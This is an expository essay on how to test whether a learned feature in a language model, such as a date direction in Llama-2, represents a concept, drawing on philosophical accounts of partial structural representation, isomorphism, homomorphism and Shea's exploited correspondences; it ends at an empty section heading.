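# Partial structural representation and how to test whether a learned feature represents a concept

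## What a claim that a feature represents a concept says

Partial structural representation is the idea that something inside a system can represent something outside it by mirroring only some of the relations that hold there. For example, a street map keeps the order of the junctions along a road but leaves out how steep the road is. Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain how minds and brains represent the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends theories of this family to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by studying their internal parts. Researchers in that field often find a part of a network that responds to a colour, a date or an emotion, and name the part after the concept, which implies that the part represents it. That is a substantial claim,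 and researchers need to know what it commits them to before they can test it.

### Activations, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In Meta's Llama-2 models, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer adds its output to the list it received and passes the sum to the next layer.

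A *direction* in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the list. The sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far the activation lies along the direction. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hypothesis that concepts correspond to such directions, with the sum measuring roughly how strongly the concept is present. They regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

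In the best-known study of a direction for time, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed Llama-2 the titles and creators of 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and, separately, the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They recorded the activation at the last token of each input, then trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the activation. They used linear regression, so the probe's weights define a direction, and the further along it an activation lies, the later the predicted date. On entries the probe had not seen in training, the largest model gave an R² of 0.885 for release dates and 0.835 for years of death, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Nonlinear probes did hardly better. So Llama-2 has a direction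 along which songs line up roughly from early to late. This does not settle whether the direction *represents* how early or late something happened. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found.

A probe needs somebody to choose the concept beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those strengths to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimises

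$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

which is the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that pushes the strengths towards zero. A dictionary entry, together with its strength on a given input, is a *latent*. The label comes last: someone, or another model, looks at the inputs on which a latent is strongest and guesses what they have in common. A latent that was strong on hits of the 1970s might get the label "seventies", and the label would need as much checking as the probe's direction does.

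### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. In one of them, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. The same paper also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which belong to the picture of the dog. Researchers who agree that features are internal still disagree about what kind of thing they are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and nodes of circuits among the candidates, and attributes the ambiguity to a real dispute about the right level of analysis.

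Philosophers of mind distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. In the running example, the vehicle is a direction in Llama-2's activation space and the content is supposedly a date. From here on, "feature" means a component inside the network (a neuron, a direction or a latent) that someone has proposed as a vehicle, never a property of the input. This definition is weaker than the one Barez and colleagues adopt, which requires a feature to be predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. Their definition suits a survey of established findings, but here it would decide by definition what the tests have to find out.

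A claim that a feature represents a concept can be right about the content but wrong about the vehicle, or the reverse. Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single neuron, in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2 model, whose activity correlates at 0.77 with release date. Working on the same model and the same kind of data, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found that dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, so that simple linear readouts can roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. By adding vectors that trace this curve to the activations, Modell could shift the years that the model gave for famous songs, films and books. The neuron, the straight direction and the curve are therefore all candidate vehicles for the same content. They need not conflict, since the straight direction may well capture a one-dimensional projection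 of the curve. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one structure that steers a model towards a concept does not show that it is the only such structure, or the whole of the representation.

Content is harder to determine, because many properties occur together in ordinary data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a search for the part of the activation that carries the year in a prompt. Swapping in the corresponding part from a prompt with a different year changed the tense of the model's verb accordingly. But in early layers, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers from prompts where they were not years. At those layers, "four-digit number that looks like a year" seems a better description of the content than "year".

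Even for real years, a layer could represent more than one relation. *The Other Mind* (2025) had models rate how similar two years are, and tested whether probes at each layer could predict three distances between them: a logarithmic distance between the numbers, a distance in spelling, and a distance measured from a reference time. The years 1999 and 2000 are adjacent numbers, but their spellings differ in every digit. Saying only that a layer "represents years" leaves unclear which of these relations it is supposed to preserve.

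### What a concept does

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) avoids the old and unresolved dispute over what concepts are by asking what they do. Concepts sort things. The concept *metro*, for example, applies to the systems in Munich and London and not to other things. Concepts also support tasks, so a child who has the concept of addition can solve new sums. This ability comes in degrees, since the child may manage positive numbers but fail with negative ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Networks may well have other concepts, and Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that no human vocabulary covers, but a comparison with human data can only be about human concepts.

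Concepts are also related to one another. Freiesleben mentions these relations but sets them aside. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) focus on them in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They take their tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts have to be. On that account, concepts apply to things in the world, act as causes and effects in thinking, and are parts of other concepts, as *water* and *solid* are of *ice*.

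The concept of a date, for example, separates works of the 1950s from works of the 1990s. It also supports tasks such as choosing a tense or deciding which of two films could have influenced the other. Its relations are unusually orderly: dates form a single line, "earlier than" is transitive, years nest inside decades, and any two dates are a definite distance apart. A feature could sort old works from new quite reliably while preserving hardly any of these relations, so a theory based on preserved relations requires more than accurate classification.

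### What must hold for the claim to be true

Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for any activation. In that sense Llama-2 trivially has representations, so there is nothing to test. Two proposals define a stronger sense.

Freiesleben's definition has two conditions. A model represents a learned concept C in a part U if U becomes active when the model processes instances of C (*coactivation*), and if removing or manipulating U eliminates or changes the role C plays in the model's predictions (*functional role*). A part that represents addition, for example, is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer do sums it could do before. The definition is broad enough to cover any part of a model, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) brings it into a discussion of how sparse-autoencoder latents relate to human concepts. The definition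 fits yes-or-no concepts best. For a graded concept such as date, where everything has some value, coactivation has to mean that the feature's value rises and falls with the date. Freiesleben adds in a footnote that models mostly represent concepts only approximately, but the two conditions set no threshold for how close the approximation must be.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from a picture of the whole system. An upstream part takes an input $s$ and produces an activation $h(s)$. A downstream part takes $h(s)$ and produces the output. In Llama-2, with the activation read at layer 50, the layers up to that point are upstream and the remaining ones downstream. The system performs a task $D$, which Harding defines as a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Running the system on all of these inputs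 gives a pattern of activations, $h(D)$. This pattern represents a property $Z$ if three criteria hold:

- *Information*: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform $D$.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$ in $D$.

Harding offers these as building blocks that many philosophical accounts share, and does not insist that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Information and Use play much the same role as Freiesleben's two conditions, but Information is easier to satisfy than coactivation because a part that was inactive whenever the concept was present would also carry information about it.

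In Harding's account, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, because a single activation is uninformative without a way to decode it, just as one flash of a lamp means nothing without a code. Establishing that a feature represents something therefore requires seeing how its activations differ across many inputs, however striking any one input may be.

Misrepresentation is one of the criteria because people want to explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion only makes sense if an activation can stand for the wrong part of speech, which is different from carrying no information about parts of speech. In the time example, suppose the activation for a song from 1975 lies among those for songs from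 the 1990s, and the model answers "1994". If the direction represents dates, the model has the song's date wrong, and shifting the activation back along the direction should improve the answer. Not everyone accepts this criterion, but the possibility that a feature can misrepresent an input is a large part of what separates representation from mere correlation.

### Why the task and the inputs belong in the claim

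Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, partly for practical reasons. A researcher always examines activations while the system is doing something, and "use" has no meaning until its purpose is specified. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this gives up too much generality. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If something counts as a representation only for a single task, it seems to explain very little.

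The objection fairly describes what researchers would eventually like to conclude. But they gather evidence one task at a time, and a feature that affects verb tense may play no part when the model identifies the older of two songs. Harding's scheme still allows them to test a range of tasks and then make the broader claim.

A claim that a feature represents a concept also needs to specify carefully which inputs it covers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions and obtained a direction that did so cleanly. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few examples, false answers lay towards the direction's "true" end. The direction might have tracked only which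 answer was expected of the model, so they trained a new one on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. During a long conversation about whether the model was conscious, the new direction's ordering of true and false answers also reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. This could mean that the model's representation of the facts changed, or that the direction never represented factuality. In either case, "this direction represents factuality" was a good description for some inputs and a bad one for others.

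Dates have not been tested as dramatically, but Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting ten random tokens before a name made their probes noticeably worse, while a question about the date made little difference.

### The parts of a testable claim

Freiesleben complains that research on concepts in networks relies on striking images and anecdotes, and asks for falsifiable hypotheses. Such a hypothesis about the time direction would have to specify six things.

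| Part of the claim | For the time direction |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The direction that the probe found in layer 50 of the largest Llama-2 model, read at the last token of the title |
| Content | The date on which the work came out |
| Reference structure | Release dates from a public database, with their order and the distances between them |
| Inputs | Titles with their creators' names, 1950 to 2020, with no other text in front |
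| Task | Stating when the work came out, scored by the error in years |
| Degree of match | A figure chosen beforehand, for instance the right order for nine pairs of works in ten |

The *reference structure* is the human-side data one compares the feature with. It is easy to choose for calendar dates. For emotions, it might be people's ratings of how similar two feelings are, and for animals, it might be a taxonomy. In both of these cases, choosing different data could change the conclusion about whether the feature represents the concept.

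A claim about what a feature represents should also state what it does not represent. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, so a direction found with those pictures may represent *orange* instead of *basketball*. Orange is then a *nuisance attribute*, a property that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it in the data. The time data have at least one nuisance attribute, the type of work, because songs, films and books are not spread evenly over the decades, as Gurnee and Tegmark note. A feature that only distinguished books from songs would therefore predict dates a little better than chance.

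The degree of match depends on which relations we count. Gurnee and Tegmark retrained their probes on only the few dimensions along which the activations vary most, then added more dimensions step by step. The rank correlation, which depends only on whether the dates are in the right order, rose much faster than R², which also depends on the actual years. With few dimensions, then, the same activations could count as representing the order of the dates but not the years themselves.

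## How a representation can match its target only in part

A representation that preserves the order of dates but not the years themselves is one kind of partial match. Some partial matches have gaps and others contain mistakes, and a researcher who doesn't distinguish them will not know what a feature gets wrong. Philosophers of science worked out most of the relevant definitions while thinking about scientific models, which also have gaps and mistakes.

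### Structures and the maps between them

A *relational structure* is a set of items, its domain, together with one or more relations among them. For example, the domain could be four events, A, B, C and D, that happened in that order. The relation "earlier than" is then six ordered pairs: (A, B), (A, C), (A, D), (B, C), (B, D) and (C, D). Suppose a network has a direction along which the four events have positions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. These positions form a second structure, with the relation "lower than". If they run $a$, $b$, $d$, $c$ from lowest to highest, the network puts the last two events in the wrong order.

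To compare the two structures, we need a map between their items. In a *structural correspondence*, the map goes from internal items to target items, and relations among the internal items mirror relations among the target items. Here the map pairs each position with the event whose name produced it. Philosophers of science usually write the map from the target to the model, as a function $f$ with $f(A)=a$, $f(B)=b$ and so on. When each item has exactly one partner, the map can be reversed.

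The strictest kind of map is an *isomorphism*. It pairs off the two domains one to one with nothing left over, and a relation $R$ holds between two items exactly when the corresponding relation $R'$ holds between their partners:

$$R(x,y)\iff R'(f(x),f(y)).$$

In the example, the order matches for five of the six pairs. A comes before B, C and D, and $a$ lies lower than $b$, $c$ and $d$. B comes before C and D, and $b$ lies lower than $c$ and $d$. But C comes before D while $c$ lies higher than $d$, so $f$ is not an isomorphism of order.

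A different map between the same two structures, in which C goes with $d$ and D with $c$, would fit all six pairs. Some such map exists for any two orders of four items. This one is useless because it assigns two positions to events that did not produce them. Since structural matches are so easy to find (a standard objection to theories of this family), something other than the quality of the match has to determine which position goes with which event. In a network, we can use the input that produced the activation.

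A *homomorphism* only has to preserve relations in one direction: if $R(x,y)$ holds, then $R'(f(x),f(y))$ holds too. Several items may share a partner. For example, mapping years to decades is a homomorphism for the relation "no later than". The year 1971 is no later than 1975, and their shared decade, the 1970s, is no later than itself. The reverse inference from decades to years fails, because 1975 is later than 1971 even though both map to the 1970s. In the example of the four events, $f$ is not even a homomorphism, because C is earlier than D but $c$ is not lower than $d$.

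### Partial structures

These definitions assume that a relation either holds or fails for each pair of items. Scientists often do not know which. The philosophers Newton da Costa and Steven French developed *partial structures* to allow for this, and Bueno, French and Ladyman (2002), in *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical*, set out the definitions. Each relation $R$ now sorts all the possible pairs of items into three sets:

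- $R_1$, the pairs for which the relation holds
- $R_2$, the pairs for which it fails
- $R_3$, the pairs for which it is undefined whether it holds or fails

If $R_3$ is empty, $R$ is an ordinary relation. A map $f$ is a *partial isomorphism* if it pairs off the two domains one to one and, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$R_1(x,y)\iff R_1'(f(x),f(y))\quad\text{and}\quad R_2(x,y)\iff R_2'(f(x),f(y)).$$

Undefined pairs must therefore correspond to undefined pairs, since every pair belongs to exactly one of the three sets. Lutz (2019), in *Generalizing empirical adequacy II*, points out that this is awkward when $R_3$ stands for what scientists do not yet know. A theory that settles a question still open in the data fails to match them, and one that leaves open exactly the same questions as the data matches only until someone answers one of those questions.

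Bueno and colleagues introduced the *partial homomorphism* for a different reason, which is that data and theoretical models generally do not contain the same number of items. Its conditions run one way only:

$$R_1(x,y)\Rightarrow R_1'(f(x),f(y))\quad\text{and}\quad R_2(x,y)\Rightarrow R_2'(f(x),f(y)).$$

The domains can now differ in size, and a pair for which the relation is undefined can correspond to any pair. Despite the name, a partial homomorphism can be harder to find than an ordinary one, because it must preserve the cases where a relation fails as well as those where it holds. Lutz notes that when no pair is undefined, the two conditions together require that the relation hold for a pair if and only if it holds for the corresponding pair. For example, the map from years to decades is an ordinary homomorphism for "no later than" but not a partial one, because the relation fails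 for 1975 and 1971 but holds between their decades, which are both the 1970s.

Neither definition allows even one definite mistake, however many pairs there are. In the four-event example, (C, D) belongs to $R_1$ and $(c,d)$ belongs to $R_2'$, so $f$ is neither a partial isomorphism nor a partial homomorphism.

Lutz discusses a case from the 1930s, when the Londons' equation gave a largely correct description of the magnetic field in a superconductor but contradicted the "acceleration equation" of the older electromagnetic theory. Bueno had suggested that partial structures could let the older theory still count as matching the phenomena, because it might have left the newly discovered relation undefined. Lutz, following the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, replies that the older theory did not leave it undefined, because the acceleration equation implies that the relation definitely fails among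 the measured quantities, when in fact it definitely holds.

### Four ways of being partial

The formal definition covers undefined cases, but a match can be partial in at least three other ways. The same example can illustrate all four. Suppose event A happens in 1950, B in 1960, C in 1990 and D in 1992. A probe reads years off the direction and gives 1953 for A, 1961 for B, 1991 for C and 1988 for D.

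The relation may be *undefined* for some pairs. If historians could not tell whether C or D came first, (C, D) and (D, C) would both belong to $R_3$. The map from events to positions would then be a partial homomorphism whichever order the network gave them, because all the other pairs correspond correctly. It would not be a partial isomorphism, because the network would have a definite order for C and D and the historians would not. The relation could also be undefined in the network. If $c$ and $d$ changed places from one prompt to the next, we might treat "lower than" as undefined for them, and then the map from positions to events would be a partial homomorphism.

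A feature may mirror only some relations. The probe puts C and D in the wrong order, but it preserves the relation "at least five years earlier than". That relation holds for every pair in the list except (C, D), which are two years apart. The same is true of the probe's years, which put A eight years before B, B more than 25 years before both C and D, and C and D only three years apart. So the same direction gives an isomorphism for the coarser relation but not for "earlier than".

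French (2021), in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, informally explains partial isomorphism in a similar way, as a correspondence between certain relations of one structure and certain relations of the other. The formal definition, however, requires every relation in the structure to match.

The match may cover *only some items*. The direction orders A, B and C perfectly if D is left out, and A, B and D perfectly if C is left out. French restates the definitions so that $f$ itself may be partial, which allows for items without partners. The notion that fits here is an isomorphism between parts of two structures. Lutz warns that French and Ladyman once also used "partial isomorphism" in this different sense.

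Finally, a relation may hold *in most cases but not all*. In the example, this happens when all four events are included and "earlier than" is defined for every pair, but the direction orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly. None of the three philosophical definitions of partial isomorphism covers this case, although it is the most common in practice. The time direction in Llama-2, for instance, puts thousands of works roughly in order but reverses many individual pairs. A numerical score can record how many pairs are ordered correctly, but it has to allow errors that the definitions forbid.

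A researcher can redescribe a mistake as a gap. The swap of C and D disappears if we declare their order undefined, drop D, or replace "earlier than" with "at least five years earlier than". Each change may be legitimate. Perhaps the archives are unclear, or D hardly appeared in the training data, or five years is as fine a distinction as the task needs. But the reason for the change has to be independent of the failure it removes. Otherwise a match is guaranteed, because even a bad ordering contains some pair of events in the right order, and we could limit the claim to that pair.

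### What a model omits and what it adds

The philosopher Mary Hesse had earlier sorted matches from mismatches, using billiard balls as a model of gas molecules. Both move and collide, and these shared properties make up the *positive analogy*. The balls' colour, hardness and shine, which the molecules lack, make up the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of properties of the balls that may or may not carry over to the molecules. Hesse found these the most interesting because they can suggest new predictions. In Bueno and colleagues' account, the three analogies correspond to the three parts of a partial relation.

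Hesse's list starts from the properties of the model, so it leaves out properties that only the target has. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, add these as the *inverse negative analogy*. For example, a gas expands freely into a vacuum, but nothing in a system of colliding balls corresponds to that. For the time direction, the nesting of years inside decades may be such a property, since a straight line has no boundaries to mark where a decade begins.

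They then define three kinds of inaccuracy. In each definition, $R$ is a relation in the target, $R'$ is the corresponding relation in the model, and $f$ maps the target to the model:

- *Abstraction*: $R$ holds between some items of the target, but $R'$ does not hold between their partners in the model.
- *Pretence*: $R$ does not hold between some items of the target, but $R'$ does hold between their partners.
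- *Simulation*: the model abstracts from one relation and pretends another for the same items.

Their example of simulation is viscosity. The viscosity of a given gas depends on density and temperature, but in the model of elastic balls it depends instead on the size and shape of the container. The model therefore replaces a real dependence with a false one.

By these definitions, the swap in the four-event example is also a simulation, because it involves both abstraction and pretence about the same two events. It is abstraction because C is earlier than D but $c$ is not lower than $d$, and pretence because $c$ is higher than $d$ although C is not later than D.

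"Abstraction" seems a poor name for half of a reversal, because it usually means omitting detail, a sense that the paper *Idealization and abstraction* refines. Pero and Suárez also introduce the term informally as neglecting features of the target, but their formula does not distinguish neglecting a feature from denying it. If the network had no order for C and D, "$c$ is lower than $d$" would fail to hold, just as it does when the order is wrong. With partial structures, we can write down the difference before we look for evidence of it, because an absent order belongs in $R_3'$ and a wrong one in $R_2'$.

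### Whether a structure-preserving map leaves room for inaccuracy

If a model represents only what it matches, it seems unable to misrepresent anything. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, tries to solve this problem by separating a model's content from its target. A homomorphism determines what the model could represent, while a person's intention or a causal process selects the actual target. If that target is not among the things the model could represent, the model misrepresents it.

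In a network, the relevant causal process would be whatever leads from a text about C to the position $c$. For the swap to count as a mistake, this process must fix which position belongs to which event. If it only picked out the four events as the target, the swap would not be a mistake, because some homomorphism always exists between two orders of four items, and the direction could therefore still represent the true history.

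Pero and Suárez object that this process alone determines what a model represents. On Bartels's own account, it can pick a target that the model does not match, and the model then represents that target, though wrongly. So a homomorphism cannot be necessary for representation. Nor can a homomorphism help when someone takes a model to be about the wrong thing. A direction that orders one set of four events matches any other four successive events equally well, so its structure would not show that a researcher had attached it to the wrong set. The wider dispute continues, and Artiga (2026) still counts Bartels among the defenders of the view that exploiting a structural correspondence makes something a paradigm case of representation.

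A second objection from Pero and Suárez is purely logical. Bartels's definition of a homomorphism is stronger than the usual one and has three conditions:

- *Completeness*: if $R(x,y)$, then $R'(f(x),f(y))$.
- *Faithfulness*: if $R'(f(x),f(y))$, then $R(x,y)$.
- *Surjectivity*: every item in the model is the partner of at least one item in the target.

A map satisfies completeness exactly when it involves no abstraction, and faithfulness exactly when it involves no pretence. Completeness therefore also rules out simulation. Bartels therefore weakens faithfulness to *minimal fidelity*. When the relation holds for a pair in the model, it now has to hold for at least one of the corresponding pairs in the target, rather than all of them. Mapping years to decades satisfies this for "no later than". The relation holds between the 1970s and themselves, and although it fails for 1975 and 1971, it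 holds for 1971 and 1975. But if every item has its own partner, as in the four-event example, minimal fidelity is the same as faithfulness.

| Map | Conditions | Abstraction | Pretence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary homomorphism | Completeness | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Bartels's homomorphism | Completeness, faithfulness, surjectivity | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Bartels's homomorphism, weakened | Completeness, minimal fidelity, surjectivity | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
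| Isomorphism | Completeness, faithfulness, one-to-one pairing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Bartels also allows a weaker form of completeness, in which some of the target's relations or items do not carry over to the model, which would allow for abstraction. Pero and Suárez reply that the resulting map no longer counts as structure-preserving, because completeness was the minimum requirement. They conclude that no structure-preserving map allows for every kind of inaccuracy, so representation cannot consist in a structural match.

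The logic is right, but the answer about weakened completeness depends partly on terminology. If we say in advance which relations and items a claim covers, the map restricted to those can be an isomorphism. But Pero and Suárez have a point that the weakened condition doesn't limit how far the map can be restricted. Bartels concedes that the content gets poorer as fewer relations and items carry over, until in the extreme case no content is left.

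Pero and Suárez still accept that structural maps are useful for judging how accurate a model is once something else has made it a representation of its target. A reviewer of da Costa and French's *Science and Partial Truth* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained of a related confusion, that the book used words like "represent" for relations between theories and models, among models, and between models and the world. Accuracy and representation are also separate questions for a feature in a network, since we can count how many order relations a direction preserves without having shown that it represents order.

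### Idealisation and margins of error

Many scientific models are deliberately inaccurate. In *Overextending Partial Structures*, Pincock (2005) argues that partial structures cannot handle even simple cases of this. French goes through Pincock's main example, a pendulum. The textbook model ignores air resistance and friction and assumes that the angle of swing $\theta$ is small enough to replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. If we plot the model's successive states, they trace the same ellipse forever. A real pendulum slows down, so its states spiral in to the centre.

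The ellipse and the spiral are not isomorphic. A defender of partial structures can add an error term, which thickens each ellipse into a tube, and then say that the tube and the real path are partially isomorphic. Pincock objects that we could get the same tubes from badly motivated or unmotivated assumptions. The partial isomorphism would be the same whether or not the assumptions were well motivated, so we cannot use it to distinguish a good idealisation from a bad one.

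French replies that no formalism should be expected to do this. Partial structures can record the idealisations. The small swing goes into $R_1$, because experimenters do keep the swing small, and air resistance and friction go into $R_2$, because the model treats them as absent. Whether it is reasonable to treat them as absent depends on experiments with pendulums. French gives a similar answer to Michael Weisberg, who wants the match between a model and the world to come in degrees. French says advocates of partial structures could build a scale for this but have not felt the need to.

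This defence of the formalism seems fair, but under it, matching structure alone does not show what a feature represents, which is what matters most for testing features. Two directions could preserve the same order relations even if one tracks dates and the other tracks a nuisance attribute that changes steadily over time. A list of matching pairs would not distinguish them, so telling them apart requires new inputs or experiments on the network.

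The lack of a scale is an easier problem to solve. Lutz argues that partial structures are bad at expressing approximation, because they allow a quantity to be only exactly known or completely unknown. A physicist who measures the intensity of a light wave usually gets a range of values at each point, which a partial structure cannot represent.

Lutz instead proposes *approximation sets*, each of which contains every complete structure compatible with the available information. Relations still have definite instances, definite non-instances and borderline cases, but each quantity has a set of permitted values. Further conditions can rule out unwanted combinations, such as an object that is both red and pink. An approximate match requires only that at least one structure in the set matches exactly. Every partial structure has an equivalent approximation set, but many approximation sets have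 no equivalent partial structure.

In the four-event example, suppose we allow the probe an error of five years either way. The permitted years are then 1948 to 1958 for A, 1956 to 1966 for B, 1986 to 1996 for C and 1983 to 1993 for D. We also require the order of the events to follow from their years. The set of permitted structures includes the true history, with the years 1950, 1960, 1990 and 1992, so the direction matches it approximately even though the probe's own years put D before C. But the set also includes structures with D before C, so we can no longer claim that the direction orders C and D.

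Approximation sets only partly answer Pincock's objection, because two sets of assumptions that produce the same tubes can still produce the same structures. They also allow for small errors in every case but not for a large error in one. If the probe gave 1955 for D, the permitted range would end at 1960, and no structure in the set would match the true history, however well the probe did on the other three events. To allow for a large error, we have to specify how many cases may fail, and by how much, before the representation no longer counts as a match.

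## When a structural match counts as representation

Setting a limit on errors does not help if a perfect match is always available. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world outside our minds. Newman argued that such knowledge would be almost empty, because we can find relations that give any collection with enough members whatever structure we like. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later argued similarly that a theory's structure cannot fix what its words refer to. Bueno and colleagues note that both arguments depend on how easily we can find an isomorphism between two structures of the same size.

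### Why matches are so easy to find

Shea (2018), in *Structural Correspondence*, a chapter of the book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, shows the problem with a group of macaques. Let $H(x,y)$ mean that macaque $x$ is above macaque $y$ in the hierarchy. Take as many neurons as there are macaques, pair them off in any way at all, and let $g(v)$ be the macaque that goes with neuron $v$. Now define a relation $V$ among the neurons:

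$$V(v_i,v_j)\iff H(g(v_i),g(v_j)).$$

Logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation, so $V$ is a relation. It holds between two neurons exactly when $H$ holds between the macaques that $g$ pairs with them, so $g$ preserves the hierarchy perfectly, although we know nothing about the neurons except how many there are.

This works even if the pairing is fixed in advance. In the four-event example, each position had to go with the event whose name produced it, and "lower than" put C and D in the wrong order. But the relation consisting of the pairs $(a,b)$, $(a,c)$, $(a,d)$, $(b,c)$, $(b,d)$ and $(c,d)$ matches the true history exactly. Nobody would accept this as evidence that the network has the order right, so a theory of representation has to explain what is wrong with the made-up relation. We could allow only "natural" relations, but Shea thinks that this would exclude too much,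 and that we would still need a reason for excluding the rest.

Partial matches make the problem worse. Bueno and colleagues concede that every ordinary isomorphism is also a partial one, so there are more partial isomorphisms to choose from. They reply that pragmatic considerations rule out most of the uninteresting matches, since scientists have aims and prefer theories that are simple or that keep accepted principles. They add that, in practice, it is hard to construct even one theory that fits the data.

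This reply is reasonable for scientific models, because a scientist chooses which relations in the model are supposed to matter. But nobody chose the relations inside a trained network. A researcher's aims can explain why the researcher finds one match more interesting than another, but not why the network represents dates, if it does.

### Exploited correspondences

Shea argues that a structural match contributes to content only if the system uses it, and first developed this idea in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). The main example is the *place cells* in a rat's hippocampus, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Together they accurately indicate where the rat is, but this alone involves no relation between the cells. The cells are not even arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in the room.

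The relation that matters is co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and when the rat is resting or about to set off, they fire in sequences that trace out routes. Shea supposes that the rat activates several sequences leading to food and then takes the route with the shortest sequence. If so, the rat uses co-activation in place of distance, which works because cells that activate one another correspond to nearby places.

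Shea calls a correspondence between an internal relation $V$ and a worldly relation $H$ *exploitable* if two conditions hold:

- Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to $V$.
- $H$, and the items that stand in it, matter to the system, given the tasks it performs.

The correspondence is *exploited* if it also helps to explain, directly, how the system performs those tasks.

The first condition deals with the made-up relation. In another of Shea's examples, also used in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025), neurons differ slightly in colour. Under some mapping, their hues may well mirror a relation among things in the person's surroundings. But no brain process takes the colour difference between two neurons as input, so the hues do not represent anything. In a network, later layers might respond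 to which of two positions is lower, but they would need a special exception for $c$ and $d$ to respond to the list of six pairs instead.

Shea also requires that $V$ exist independently of how later processing reacts to it. Otherwise we could take a system that looks up a separate response for each item and define a relation between items based on which responses are alike, which would again allow arbitrary relations.

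The second condition is that the corresponding relations in the world must matter to the user. Shea says that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a major achievement because it produced maps from which people could easily read distances that mattered to the colonial government.

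The word "directly" matters when two targets match the same internal structure. Suppose that co-activation between place cells matched differences in light more accurately than it matched distances. Shea would still say that co-activation represents distance, because light could help explain how the rat reaches its food only through its correlation with location. So the most accurate match does not always determine what is represented. In principle, the same test could distinguish a direction that tracks dates from one that tracks a nuisance attribute with the same order.

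Exploitation also gives us a way to decide how accurate a partial match has to be. Shea treats exact correspondence as an idealisation. If a rat takes nearly the best route, a roughly accurate correspondence can explain why, and the inaccuracy we allow should fit the success we want to explain. As evidence for choosing between candidate correspondences, Shea suggests asking how much the system's success would change if each match were closer or looser. The best candidate is the one for which success would change most. An error of five years hardly matters when a task only requires telling the 1950s from the 1990s, but it could put two songs released two years apart in the wrong order.

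Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, require more than Shea does. Their formal notion of partial correspondence is very permissive, since the correspondence has to hold for only some items and some types. But they also require a representational mechanism to evaluate its information, for instance by checking whether several sources agree. A time direction that later layers used without any such check would meet Shea's conditions but probably not theirs.

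It is less certain that rats work the way Shea supposes. In a reply to critics, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2021), Shea grants that the evidence that these sequences guide navigation is not yet conclusive. One possibility described by the critic Elisabeth Camp is that the rat only keeps a list of pairs of places it has moved between, in something like short sentences. Shea agrees that co-activation would then not represent distance, and that much of the cited data fits this possibility too. If the rat compares chains of co-activation, the chains do represent distance structurally, but only a single pattern spreading across the whole environment would count as a map.

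### One date or two

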